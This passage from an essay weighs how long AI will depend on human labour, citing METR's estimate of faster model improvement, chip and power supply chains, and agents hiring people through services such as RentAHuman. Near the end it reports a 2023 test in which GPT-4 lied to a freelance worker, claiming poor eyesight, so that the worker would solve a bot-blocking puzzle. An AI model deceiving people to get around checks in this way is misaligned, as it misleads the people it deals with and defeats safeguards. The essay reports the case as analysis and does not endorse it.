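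AI agents' independence from people could also rise suddenly. Suppose a project consists of five tasks, each of which must succeed before the next can begin, and agents get one attempt at each. If they complete 46% of such tasks unaided, they will finish about 2% of projects. At 90% they will finish 59% of projects, and at 99% they will finish 95%. Real agents can retry failed tasks, and if one task in a project is hard, the others may be too. Even so, people can seem indispensable until shortly before agents can do without them.

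The pace of improvement therefore matters as much as the present level. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an 11-week study in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4 times the old rate.

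If AI would have needed another ten years at the old pace to manage without people, it would need nearly eight years at 1.3 times that pace, five at twice the pace, and just over three at three times. People would have that long to secure lasting commitments while they could still withhold something AI needs. But METR's estimate comes from benchmark scores, and METR is unsure how closely those scores track what models can do in the wider world.

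Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report to mean that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it soon might.

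Mohseni's advice to track how much AI depends on people is becoming harder to follow because companies keep the best evidence private and tests that once separated weak models from strong ones are becoming less effective. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

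### Chips, power and errands

An AI that did all its own research would still need chips and electricity, and people make both. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. ASML, the Dutch company that supplies TSMC's most complex machines, employs more than 40,000 and buys parts from thousands of other firms. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first factory in Arizona by about a year because it had too few skilled workers to install the equipment.

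AI depends on this labour more to expand than to keep existing systems running. A large data centre may need several thousand workers to build but far fewer to run. An AI that aimed only to keep its existing hardware running could manage with relatively few people for some years, until chips failed and power equipment wore out. One that aimed to expand would constantly need builders, electricians and chip engineers, unless robots could replace them. A strike by these workers would therefore slow the growth of AI long before it stopped existing systems.

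Most people have no such job. They still have some indirect leverage, because chip engineers need others to grow their food, treat their illnesses and teach their children. But AI may take over many of those services before it can build its own factories. The remaining leverage would then belong to a small group of skilled workers and the companies that employ them.

AI agents have also begun to hire people for things they cannot do themselves. In a 2023 test by METR's predecessor, GPT-4, with some help from a researcher, got a freelance worker to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely wrote that it had poor eyesight. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting agents pay people to run errands such as collecting a parcel or attending a meeting. Hundreds of thousands of people soon signed up, far more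 than there were jobs for, so agents that needed a human for an errand did not depend on any particular person.
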